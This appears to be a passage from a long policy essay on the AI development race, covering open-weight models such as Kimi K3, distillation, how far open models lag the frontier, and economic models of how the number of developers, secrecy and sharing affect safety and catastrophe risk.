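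K3's weaknesses are evidence to the contrary. The British and American government testing centres' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured its ability to attack computer systems. The centres gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best models turned an average of 20 into attacks that let them run any code they liked, and K3 managed none. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

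The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason for the gap. This makes sense because the public versions of the American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a developer training on their answers would collect few useful ones. But Moonshot may instead have spent less of its limited computing power on training K3 to hack. K3 did better than the previous best open model and completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts, so it can't merely be repeating the answers safeguarded models gave. Distillation may have helped K3, but these results don't show how much.

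### Why trailing developers give models away

If open models help rivals, it is odd that developers release them at all. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, explain it with a model of a winner-takes-all race. Each developer i starts at a position dᵢ, which stands for its scientific progress, and decides whether to open its model (aᵢ = 1) or keep it closed (aᵢ = 0). If it opens, it gains δᵢ from outsiders who fix bugs, extend the model or want to join the company. But each rival j also gains something, Δᵢⱼ. Developer i's final position is

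μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + the sum of Δⱼᵢaⱼ over all rivals j.

What a developer cares about is its position compared with that of its best rival:

uᵢ = μᵢ − (the highest μⱼ among its rivals).

It therefore opens if its own gain is larger than the rise this causes in the best rival's position.

In this example, Alder, Birch and Cedar, the invented developers from earlier, now start at 100, 95 and 80, and each would gain 6 from outsiders by opening its model. Alder would gain 1 and Birch 3 by learning from Cedar's model. Alder would gain 7 and Cedar 12 from Birch's, and Birch would gain 10 and Cedar 15 from Alder's.

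| Who opens | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Opener compared with best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 95 | 80 | |
| Cedar only | 101 | 98 | 86 | Was 20 behind, now 15 behind |
| Birch only | 107 | 101 | 92 | Was 5 behind, now 6 behind |
| Alder only | 106 | 105 | 95 | Was 5 ahead, now 1 ahead |

Only Cedar benefits from opening, and the other two still have no reason to follow once it does. Cedar's release also cuts Alder's lead over Birch from 5 to 3, although neither of them released anything, because Birch learns more from Cedar than Alder does. If Alder gained 3 and Birch gained 1, Alder's lead would grow to 7, and Cedar would still want to open. So a release by a trailing developer can either narrow or widen the gap between the leaders.

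Releasing a model can also change which rival is strongest. If Cedar's model were worth 12 to Birch, releasing it would raise Birch to 107, ahead of Alder. The position Cedar has to beat would then rise by 7, more than the 6 Cedar would gain, so Cedar would keep its model closed.

Mladenovic and colleagues treat total scientific progress as the social goal. By that standard, Alder's release is the most valuable in their example because it raises the total from 275 to 306, while Cedar's raises it only to 285. But Alder also has the most to lose by opening its model. Someone who wants AI development to slow down would reject total progress as the goal and might be relieved that Alder keeps its model closed. The analysis also leaves out money and includes no measurements of how much anyone gains from openness, so it helps explain why a trailing developer might open its model but can't be used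 to predict which developers will.

Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* mentions attention, investment and talent, along with the shortage of chips, as motives for Chinese developers to release open models. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* points out that open release has let Chinese models catch up in worldwide use even though they generally lag behind the best American models in ability.

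If developers open their models because they are behind, they should keep more of them closed as they catch up. There are some signs of this. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API, although Alibaba has released the weights of many other Qwen models. OpenAI and Google, which are among the leading developers, also release the weights of weaker models and keep their best ones closed.

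### How far behind open models are

The usual way to measure the gap is to find when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag of the best open model grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Estimates made on release day therefore show a smaller gap than averages over time. This is partly why Epoch AI's average for 2026 is longer, at four months.

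The choice of test matters more. Four sets of tests gave very different results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The lags in the table come from yaroslavvb, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and CAISI, AISI's American counterpart.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
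| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 5 months | 4 months |
| Long simulated break-in (AISI) | More than 7 months | Almost 7 months |
| Nine benchmarks in five fields (CAISI) | About 8 months | Not given |

One likely reason for the longer lags is that some of the test questions are secret. Developers can train on published questions, on purpose or by accident, and the models' scores then rise faster than their abilities. CAISI used two tests that developers could not have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones.

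Long tasks also seem to reveal weaknesses that short ones miss, since a model that makes small mistakes has more chances to go wrong. AISI is cautious about this because it has only a few long tests. Hacking may be a separate weak spot. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of that size for GLM-5.3 in October 2026. But the gap isn't limited to hacking, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a seven-month gap in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

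Tests that have become too easy hide the gap. In SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5, on a scale where the best result of the period is 100. Yet by yaroslavvb's measure, the same DeepSeek release was 9.8 months behind, the widest gap on record. The gap of about 3 percent between Chinese and American models in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a few points can take a week or a year to make up.

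It is even less certain whether the gap is closing. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Mozilla compared the length of tasks that models can complete and found that open models lagged by about 4.4 months, with closed models handling tasks 1.74 times as long. Task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Forecasts like this have not done well. Dborin's *Prediction* gave 3 December 2026 as the date when an open model would reach the frontier, but on that day Raschka found that the best open model was three months behind.

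All these figures leave out models that the public can't use, such as Mythos Preview. As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the real gap to the frontier is probably larger than any of these estimates.

The lag also describes only the best open model, but the argument about contenders depends on how many developers are close. That number has grown. In November 2025, CAISI noted that more and more Chinese companies were producing models that ranked among the best Chinese and open-weight ones. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that there were four substantial providers of closed models and far more developers of open ones. Some open developers have little revenue. Z.ai brought in $105 million in 2025, but CAISI (2026) judged that the company's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in the world when it came out.

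It is harder to show that openness brought them there. USCC gives openness much of the credit for keeping Chinese developers near the frontier with so little computing power. But Z.ai also had investors, who valued it at $65 billion by July 2026. And a company with enough money can join the leading group without openness, as Meta did with its closed model Muse Spark. That model scored 155 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored 158 and the best Kimi model 152.

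### When the contender is a government

Taylor's conclusion that open models don't increase the incentive to race was about companies that want revenue. One reply is that governments race for other reasons. A government that is far behind may decide that it can't catch up, and so spend its money on other ways of protecting itself. If someone then releases a strong open model and the country's researchers learn from it, catching up could begin to look possible.

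Suppose a national AI programme costs $100 billion and the government thinks catching up would be worth $1 trillion. If the government sees a 5% chance of success, the programme is worth $50 billion on average, so it doesn't go ahead. If an open model raises the chance to 15%, the programme is worth $150 billion, and the government starts it. A company could learn just as much from the open model but, unlike the government, it would then have to sell its own model against a free one.

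This applies only to a government that wants its own frontier model. A government that mainly wants good AI for its hospitals and tax offices could use the free model and cancel its own model programme.

China shows a state promoting open release, though it isn't a clean test of this reply because its government already backs its developers. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled K3, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee regards China's open release of models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, stress a more defensive motive, describing open release as a way to make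 up for a shortage of computing power that, according to leading Chinese founders, leaves the country about two years behind the United States.

Xi's support may have limits. Cheung and Wang expect a system in which developers can release basic models freely, frontier models need a security review, and the most sensitive ones stay inside China. If that happens, open models will appear to fall further behind even if Chinese developers don't, and anyone who judges China's position by the lag of open models would underestimate how close it is.

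### The American argument over a ban

After K3 appeared, some American officials reportedly considered banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposed this in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He argues that this danger is the same whether or not the weights are open, and that the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. He accepts that many of the companies that distil American models also release weights, but he thinks it matters much more that a state trying to overtake the United States is behind them.

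Amodei would rather keep advanced chips out of China and act against large-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the frontier but not past it. He also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such tests could also lead developers to take more care, because a careful developer would fall less far behind a careless one if both had to pass. He says the tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to agree.

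Anthropic would gain from limits on its rivals' chips and on distillation. But it would also have gained from the ban, which Amodei admits would have protected American AI companies from competition. The ban would have done little to reduce the number of contenders, since Moonshot would still have had its staff, chips and methods. If Lambert is right that free models take money from closed developers, the ban would also have left more money for frontier development by keeping those models out of American businesses.

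Amodei's argument is less convincing where it separates openness from state-backed catch-up. If USCC is right, Chinese developers stay close partly because they can build on one another's published work, so open release is one way China catches up. A government could have its companies share their work privately, but it would lose the help of everyone abroad who tests and improves the models. Amodei also focuses on one rival state, while Bostrom worried about the number of developers, and Chinese weights and methods are available to developers everywhere, including American ones.

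According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee compared Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American phone companies kept buying after an official warning in 2012 because it was cheap and it worked. The committee found that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy and that no American open model offered the same performance at the same price. Its first group of recommendations is about building an American open model that can compete.

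That would add developers to the race, this time as a political response to someone else's open models. Amazon released the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December. By Raschka's measure, it was the best American open model, about three months behind the leading Chinese model and six months behind the best closed models.

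## What mathematical models of the race predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mathematically modelled the argument that close rivals make a leader careless, four years before Bostrom's paper on openness. A journal published the article in 2016. Economists have since built more detailed models, most of them in 2026. Openness makes a race more dangerous in some of these models, but in one, complete openness would stop developers from racing at all. The effect of openness depends largely on what developers can see of one another's work and whether they can react to it.

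### A race that careless developers can win

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, n developers compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so the one with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other developers, while a disaster is worth 0 to all of them. Here e is the level of enmity between developers, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

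Suppose the developers know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by going just below s − Δ, which makes winning worth about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It will therefore hold back as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can set its safety level no higher than Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. When e = 1, a lead of 0.6 allows 60% safety, while a lead of 0.2 allows 20% and leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

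If no developer knows anyone's capability, even its own, then reducing safety by a small amount ε raises a developer's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. The reduction also raises the chance of disaster by ε, but only if this developer wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the expected loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With more developers in the race, each is less likely to win, and so less likely to cause a disaster by reducing safety.

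The table shows the chance of disaster according to their formulas when e = 1 and μ = 2.

| Developers | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the danger rises with the number of developers and with how much they know about their positions in the race. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions, and with five developers there is usually a rival close behind. A leader without this information can't react in that way.

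Adding developers sometimes lowers the risk. If ability matters far more than corner-cutting (μ = 10) and each developer knows only its own capability, going from two developers to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak developers take large risks and a weak one seldom beats four others. But if every developer knows the others' capabilities too, the same change raises the risk from 10% to 22%.

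Open release would bring developers closer together in capability, which in this model is like lowering μ. With three developers and full information, halving μ from 2 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from 53% to 75%. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technologies and discoveries could also reduce enmity, e. With full information, the risk depends only on the ratio of μ to e, so if sharing halved enmity too, the risk would return to 53%. The model can't show whether sharing is dangerous, because it doesn't link sharing to μ or e.

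It also assumes that the developer with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. Two states compete, and a state whose capability minus safety is k₁ beats a rival at k₂ with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m = 1 and 98% of the time if m = 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is high. Otherwise, the states benefit from public knowledge on balance, because they may learn that their capabilities are far apart and then compete less.

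Openness may also make developers' technology more alike. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that when moving first brings an advantage, firms with similar technologies are more likely to deploy AI too early. But they also found that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experience.

### What a racing developer demands for a month of delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) holds safety effort fixed and lets developers choose their speed. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses 5% of its own computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making models more capable and serving customers.

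The danger in any month rises with the models' capability and rate of improvement, and falls as developers learn more about safety. If developers go slower, they know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend more months at each level. Gan adds up the monthly danger into a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so a hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance. The value of a month, V, is the amount by which H falls if the period lasts one month longer. At V = 1%, another month lowers H by 0.01.

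Each developer tries to maximise

exp(−H̄) × exp(−rT) × (B + Πp).

Here exp(−H̄) is the chance that nobody's work causes a catastrophe, where H̄ is the average of H across developers. The factor exp(−rT) discounts a payoff T months away at a monthly rate of r. If there is no catastrophe, every developer ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π, such as commercial leadership. A developer's chance of winning the prize, p, depends on when it arrives. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by exp(κ).

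Suppose N developers are level and one considers finishing a month earlier. Its work accounts for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so it adds V/N. It gains r because its payoff comes a month sooner. Its chance of the prize also rises from 1/N by about κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). That increases its expected final value by a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the industry will be worth. The developer keeps speeding up until the extra hazard equals the gain:

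V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is how much safer a month of delay must make the world before a racing developer will accept the delay. Impatience, r, is multiplied by N because a developer that speeds up keeps the whole benefit of being early, while the danger it adds falls on all N developers. The rest is what the developer can take from rivals, where κ measures how much a head start helps, N − 1 is the number of rivals, and π measures how much is at stake.

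For three developers, Gan uses r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. A year's head start over two level rivals then raises a developer's chance of the prize from 33% to 55%. The condition becomes

V = 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5%,

or about 8.3% a month.

A common rule would set the same research share for every developer. They would all arrive together, so none could win the prize by being faster, and they would weigh the whole of V against r. The best rule for the group therefore stops at V = r, or 0.25% a month. Developers in a race would each refuse another month of delay that reduced the hazard by 5%, even though they would want it as a group.

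| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

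By the same formula, developers demand 5.0% a month when there are two of them, 10.6% when there are four and about 12.5% when there are five. The table shows the same result for four and five because in both cases the developers put everything except the fixed 5% for safety into capability research, leaving nothing for customers.

Gan assumes that at any given research share the industry as a whole is equally dangerous whether it has two developers or five, so the number of developers matters only through their incentives. If each new developer instead adds its own danger, all of them may put less of their computing power into research as the field grows. Even then, total risk rose as the number of developers increased from one to five in every case Gan calculated.

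One developer can't reduce the risk much by slowing down alone. If one of three slows to the common rule's 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%.

### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so they are not results of the model. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ so that three developers would spend exactly half. The model's results are in the other rows of the table, which show how much would change with fewer rivals, a lottery or a common rule.

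Those rows depend heavily on the starting assumptions. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a racing developer demands only 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the probability to 3.8%. The rule then prevents a catastrophe in about 21 cases out of 100, instead of 69. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers typically put the probability at 5% to 10%, although they were not estimating it for a takeoff at full speed. If the probability is below about 12%, the model no longer fits its own starting point, because impatience alone would make developers spend more than half their computing power on research.

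These results all also depend on delay making AI safer. In the main calculation, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. If the research taught developers nothing, a slower pace would only prolong exposure to the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

Gan also leaves customer revenue out of the developers' payoffs. The omission is large because, under the common rule, nearly 95% of computing power would serve customers for almost six years. Income from those customers might make a slow pace much more attractive than it is in the model, or less attractive if Ball is right that good margins last only a few months after each release. Taylor's model includes revenue but leaves out danger.

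### Why complete sharing would slow developers down

In Gan's model, if every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from one shared frontier. A developer that advances this frontier by a month then brings everyone's arrival forward by a month. Because nobody gains a head start, each of the N developers still has a 1/N chance of winning the prize, and the term with κ disappears.

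The developer also has to count more of the danger. When it worked in secret, finishing a month earlier sped up only its own share of the industry's work and added V/N to the hazard. Now finishing a month earlier speeds up everyone's work and adds all of V, while the developer's own gain is still r. It therefore stops at V = r, the same point as under the common rule, without anyone setting a limit on research.

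In Gan's model, developers slow down only because speed no longer puts them ahead. This differs from Ball and Lambert's argument about lost profits. Lower profits would not change the pace in Gan's model, because computing power doubles every six months no matter what anyone earns, and V = r includes neither the prize nor the value of the business.

Unless developers publish their findings immediately, part of the contest between them returns. With Gan's κ, a developer that withholds its findings for four months has a 40% chance of beating two otherwise equal rivals to the prize, compared with 33% if it has no head start. Developers also have to publish everything, because one that builds on others' work while keeping its own best research secret still has a reason to hurry. Leading American developers are roughly in this position when they read Chinese papers and don't publish their own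 methods.

The third difficulty is foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model. If American developers share everything and a foreign developer shares nothing, the foreign developer has all their findings plus its own and could get ahead of them. The American developers would then have a reason to race against it, even though they no longer race against one another. Sharing findings only among domestic developers might prevent this, but the whole industry would have to keep them secret.

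Open-weight releases fall well short of the complete sharing Gan describes, since they needn't include the methods behind a model and the leading developers rarely release their best models this way. Complete sharing is also unlikely to start by itself. Mladenovic and colleagues show that all developers will stay closed if each would gain less from opening its model than any of its rivals would. In that case, complete sharing would need a law or an agreement, and someone would have to check for hidden research.

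### When developers can watch each other slow down

In Gan's model, each developer picks a fixed research share. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, model two firms that can change speed at any time in response to each other. A firm's speed ranges from 0 to 1. Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, improves at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety can handle. Beyond that point, it strikes at a rate λ and ends both firms' profits. Pacing here means advancing at speed g, just within the safe limit.

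A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard λ is below that amount, racing pays better for both, and no agreement to pace will last. When λ is above (1 − g)α, a leader does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does, so pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Between these two thresholds, both are equilibria, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. If the hazard grows as the firms get further ahead of safety, a kind of average replaces λ.

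In the middle case, neither firm wants to race if the other holds back, so it isn't the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described. The heads of two leading developers have said much the same about themselves. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, and answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements don't commit either man to anything, and they don't show what either would do with a chance to get ahead.

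Fudenberg and Koh then add secrecy by assuming that a firm's new models become visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys them, after a lag L. Each firm's strategy is to pace until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then to race permanently. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond, and keeps it afterwards.

The table applies their formulas to two firms that start level with each other at the edge of safety, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant λ. The payoffs are multiples of a firm's current profit.

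| Hazard λ | Payoff if both pace | Payoff if both race | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | Any |

At λ = 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but if new models stay hidden for longer than 0.61 units of time, each firm can do even better by cheating. At that threshold, the cheating firm's lead is 0.3, which makes its profit about 36% higher than if the two were level. When the technology is more dangerous, pacing can withstand longer concealment, because a firm that cheats is also more likely to lose everything.

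This matters for real developers because they often withhold their best models from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Open weights help little because they let outsiders examine only the models a developer has released, not the one it is training now. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as staff of the testing organisation METR, inside the companies to report on models before release. That would shorten L without giving rivals anything to copy.

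### Why transparency helps in one model and harms in another

Armstrong and colleagues found that developers are safest when they know nothing about one another, while Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes pacing harder. The results differ because the developers in Armstrong's model choose their precautions once and can't respond to what anyone else does. They can use information only to judge how close the race is, and they take fewer precautions when it is close. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can retaliate, so each can risk going slowly, knowing it will soon find out if the other speeds up.

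The models also concern different facts, one being how capable a rival is and the other whether it has kept to an agreed pace. A single report could reveal both. An evaluator who confirms that a developer has not sped up may also reveal that it is only a month behind the leader, which could make the leader less careful if it doubts the agreement will hold.

*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh finished two months before their paper on pacing, models a race in which a firm that stops can never restart and its rival notices only after a random delay. If rivals usually notice too late, both firms may race forever, and disaster is then certain. Faster detection generally helps. But if each firm suspects that the other might never stop, faster detection also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, a moderate improvement in monitoring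 can therefore undo an arrangement in which both would have stopped early, and only a much larger improvement restores it.

Safety warnings raise a similar problem, because reporting a dangerous capability also suggests that the developer has made progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of a danger so that others can defend against it. A rival then decides whether to speed up. The proof makes speeding up look more dangerous but also makes the laboratory look further ahead.

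In an invented example that fits Ding's equations, it is worthwhile for the rival to speed up if a laboratory that publishes a warning has at least a 50% chance of being advanced. Of all laboratories that find such a danger, 70% are advanced. These have more to lose from a faster rival, so they publish only 9% of their findings, while the others publish 21%. Exactly half the published warnings therefore come from advanced laboratories, and the rival speeds up after 40% of warnings. If a government doubles the laboratories' benefit from publishing, both publication rates double, to 18% and 42%, and the rival speeds up after 80% of warnings. Because there are also twice as many warnings, the total number of times the rival speeds up quadruples.

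Ding also shows that if a laboratory publishes warnings only to make an accident less likely, they still reduce the overall risk when rivals speed up, because the laboratory would keep quiet if they didn't. A confidential channel to a smaller group of defenders can also make rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning.

### Whether new developers bring new resources

In Gan's model, adding a developer adds computing power to the industry. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead keeps the industry's total resources fixed, however many firms share them. The firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, and each divides its resources between speed and safety. When there are more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner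 and is more likely to be catastrophic.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical value, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago Harris School (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. Below the critical number of firms, the extra resources also make AGI safer because firms can do more safety work, but above it they make catastrophe more likely.

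Open weights could produce either kind of new developer. A startup that builds on an open-weight model and competes for the same scarce chips and staff resembles the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. A government that responds to an open-weight model by funding its own programme adds new resources, as in Gan's model. In both mathematical models, more developers mean more risk, though Gan's result is partly numerical and might not hold with other inputs.

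The two models differ more on whether rivals will follow a developer that slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect the others to slow down too if one firm convincingly commits to going slowly. In Gan's model, when one of N developers slows slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize, Π, is worth more than N(N − 2) times B, the value of an ordinary surviving business. If it is worth less, they speed up. The threshold is three times B with three developers and fifteen times B with five. In Gan's main example, the prize is exactly at the threshold, so slowing slightly has no effect on rivals.

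### Which assumptions someone could measure

The lag between finishing a model and showing it to outsiders should be the easiest to measure, because developers know both dates. Evaluators with access to internal models could check those dates. Each company also has records of how much of its computing power goes to research, customers and safety. Publishing those shares would show whether Gan's 50% is realistic and whether new developers add chips to the industry or compete for existing ones.

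The value of a lead is harder to measure, but there is some evidence about how closely developers' releases follow one another. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examines 30 model versions that were at the public frontier when released. Eight were Anthropic's, and they came out a median of one week after a rival's. Developers may hold finished models until a competitor releases one, in which case release dates are a poor guide to who is ahead. The short gap may also be partly chance, since eight releases is a small sample and frontier models come out often.

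A better test of κ would measure how many customers a developer gains for each month that its model is the best, and how many it keeps after a rival catches up. If customers switch back quickly, a head start is worth little, and the contest in Gan's model is weaker than the calibration assumes. Halving κ lowers the probability of catastrophe with three racing developers from 75% to 49%. But nobody has yet won the prize that developers expect at the end of a takeoff, and ordinary sales might be a poor guide to it.

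Enmity and the danger itself are mostly matters of judgement. Researchers can count the faults that extra months of testing reveal and how many of them developers fix, which would give some idea of what a delay is worth, but they can't observe how often a takeoff ends in catastrophe. Yet even whether competition is too fast or too slow depends on the danger. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* also models the timing of releases, and counts the benefits to customers that developers can't charge for. In its model, if a release costs 0.6% of annual revenue, a planner seeking the greatest total benefit would release new models six times a year, while competing firms would release them only four times.

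## Does business use of AI feed the race or steady it?

At least one leading developer, Anthropic, gets most of its income from businesses, and business spending on AI is growing quickly across the industry. One view is that each new business customer speeds up the race, because the money pays for the next frontier model and most of it goes to whichever developer has the best model now. Another view is that business customers steady the race, because a customer such as a bank wants a cheap, dependable model. A developer that sells to banks therefore has less reason to be first and could lose customers by releasing a model carelessly. Both views could be right, but about different customers.

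### Who pays for the next model

According to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), business spending on AI products and services reached $177 billion by September 2026, compared with $33 billion the year before. Frontier developers received 69% of the money, up from 50%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it gains if people believe the market is booming.

In *An update on AI's most important number*, Epoch AI researchers You and Bye (2026) describe a "compute feedback loop" in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys computing power, and computing power produces better AI. They estimate that by August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $105 billion a year, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

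In 2025, Anthropic's revenue covered only part of its spending on computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the company took in $4.5 billion and spent $2.7 billion on computing power to serve its customers. That left $1.8 billion, less than half of the $4.1 billion it spent on computing power for research. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that by the second quarter of 2026, revenue was $11.6 billion, which more than covered the $5.6 billion cost of computing power for customers and research together.

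In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose by another $5.2 billion, to $16.8 billion. Its spending on computing power rose by about $4 billion, to nearly $10 billion, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic must have arranged much of that capacity earlier, so third-quarter sales didn't directly pay for it. But revenue and computing spending have grown together, as one would expect from the feedback loop.

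Investors still supply much more cash than customers do. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, while a single funding round in May raised $65 billion. Investors put in this much because they expect revenue to keep growing. If business demand fell, a developer could therefore lose more in investment than in sales.

Anthropic has also committed to spending far more on computing than its customers have committed to paying it. Tully counts $630 billion in agreements for computing capacity, of which Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion in future payments, less than 3% of what Anthropic must pay its suppliers. The company told investors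 that it has to "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its own commitments. A developer in this position can't easily spend six months on more testing while a rival has the best model.

Long contracts would relieve some of the pressure. Anthropic has been offering large customers cheaper tokens if they agree to a minimum spend over several years. Income from such a contract would continue even if the next model came out late.

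Most businesses contribute very little to AI developers' revenue. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses data on what customers of Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, pay for AI. It reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. These are mostly technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. The median company in this group spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median company overall spends $16. The most capable models, such as Fable and OpenAI's Astra, accounted for 69.5% of spending in October.

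The businesses that fund frontier development are largely the ones that want frontier models. If a government helped ten thousand ordinary firms start using AI, and each spent as little as the median firm does now, frontier developers' revenue would barely change. It would change more if a few hundred software companies cut their AI budgets. Some of those companies pay for AI with investors' money, so a bad year for venture capital could slow the cycle in which business spending funds frontier development, even if AI remained just as useful.

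### Customers and researchers want the same chips

Lambert remarks in Interconnects that Chinese developers can use more of their chips for training because they have fewer customers. Epoch AI's figures for computing costs in 2025 support this.

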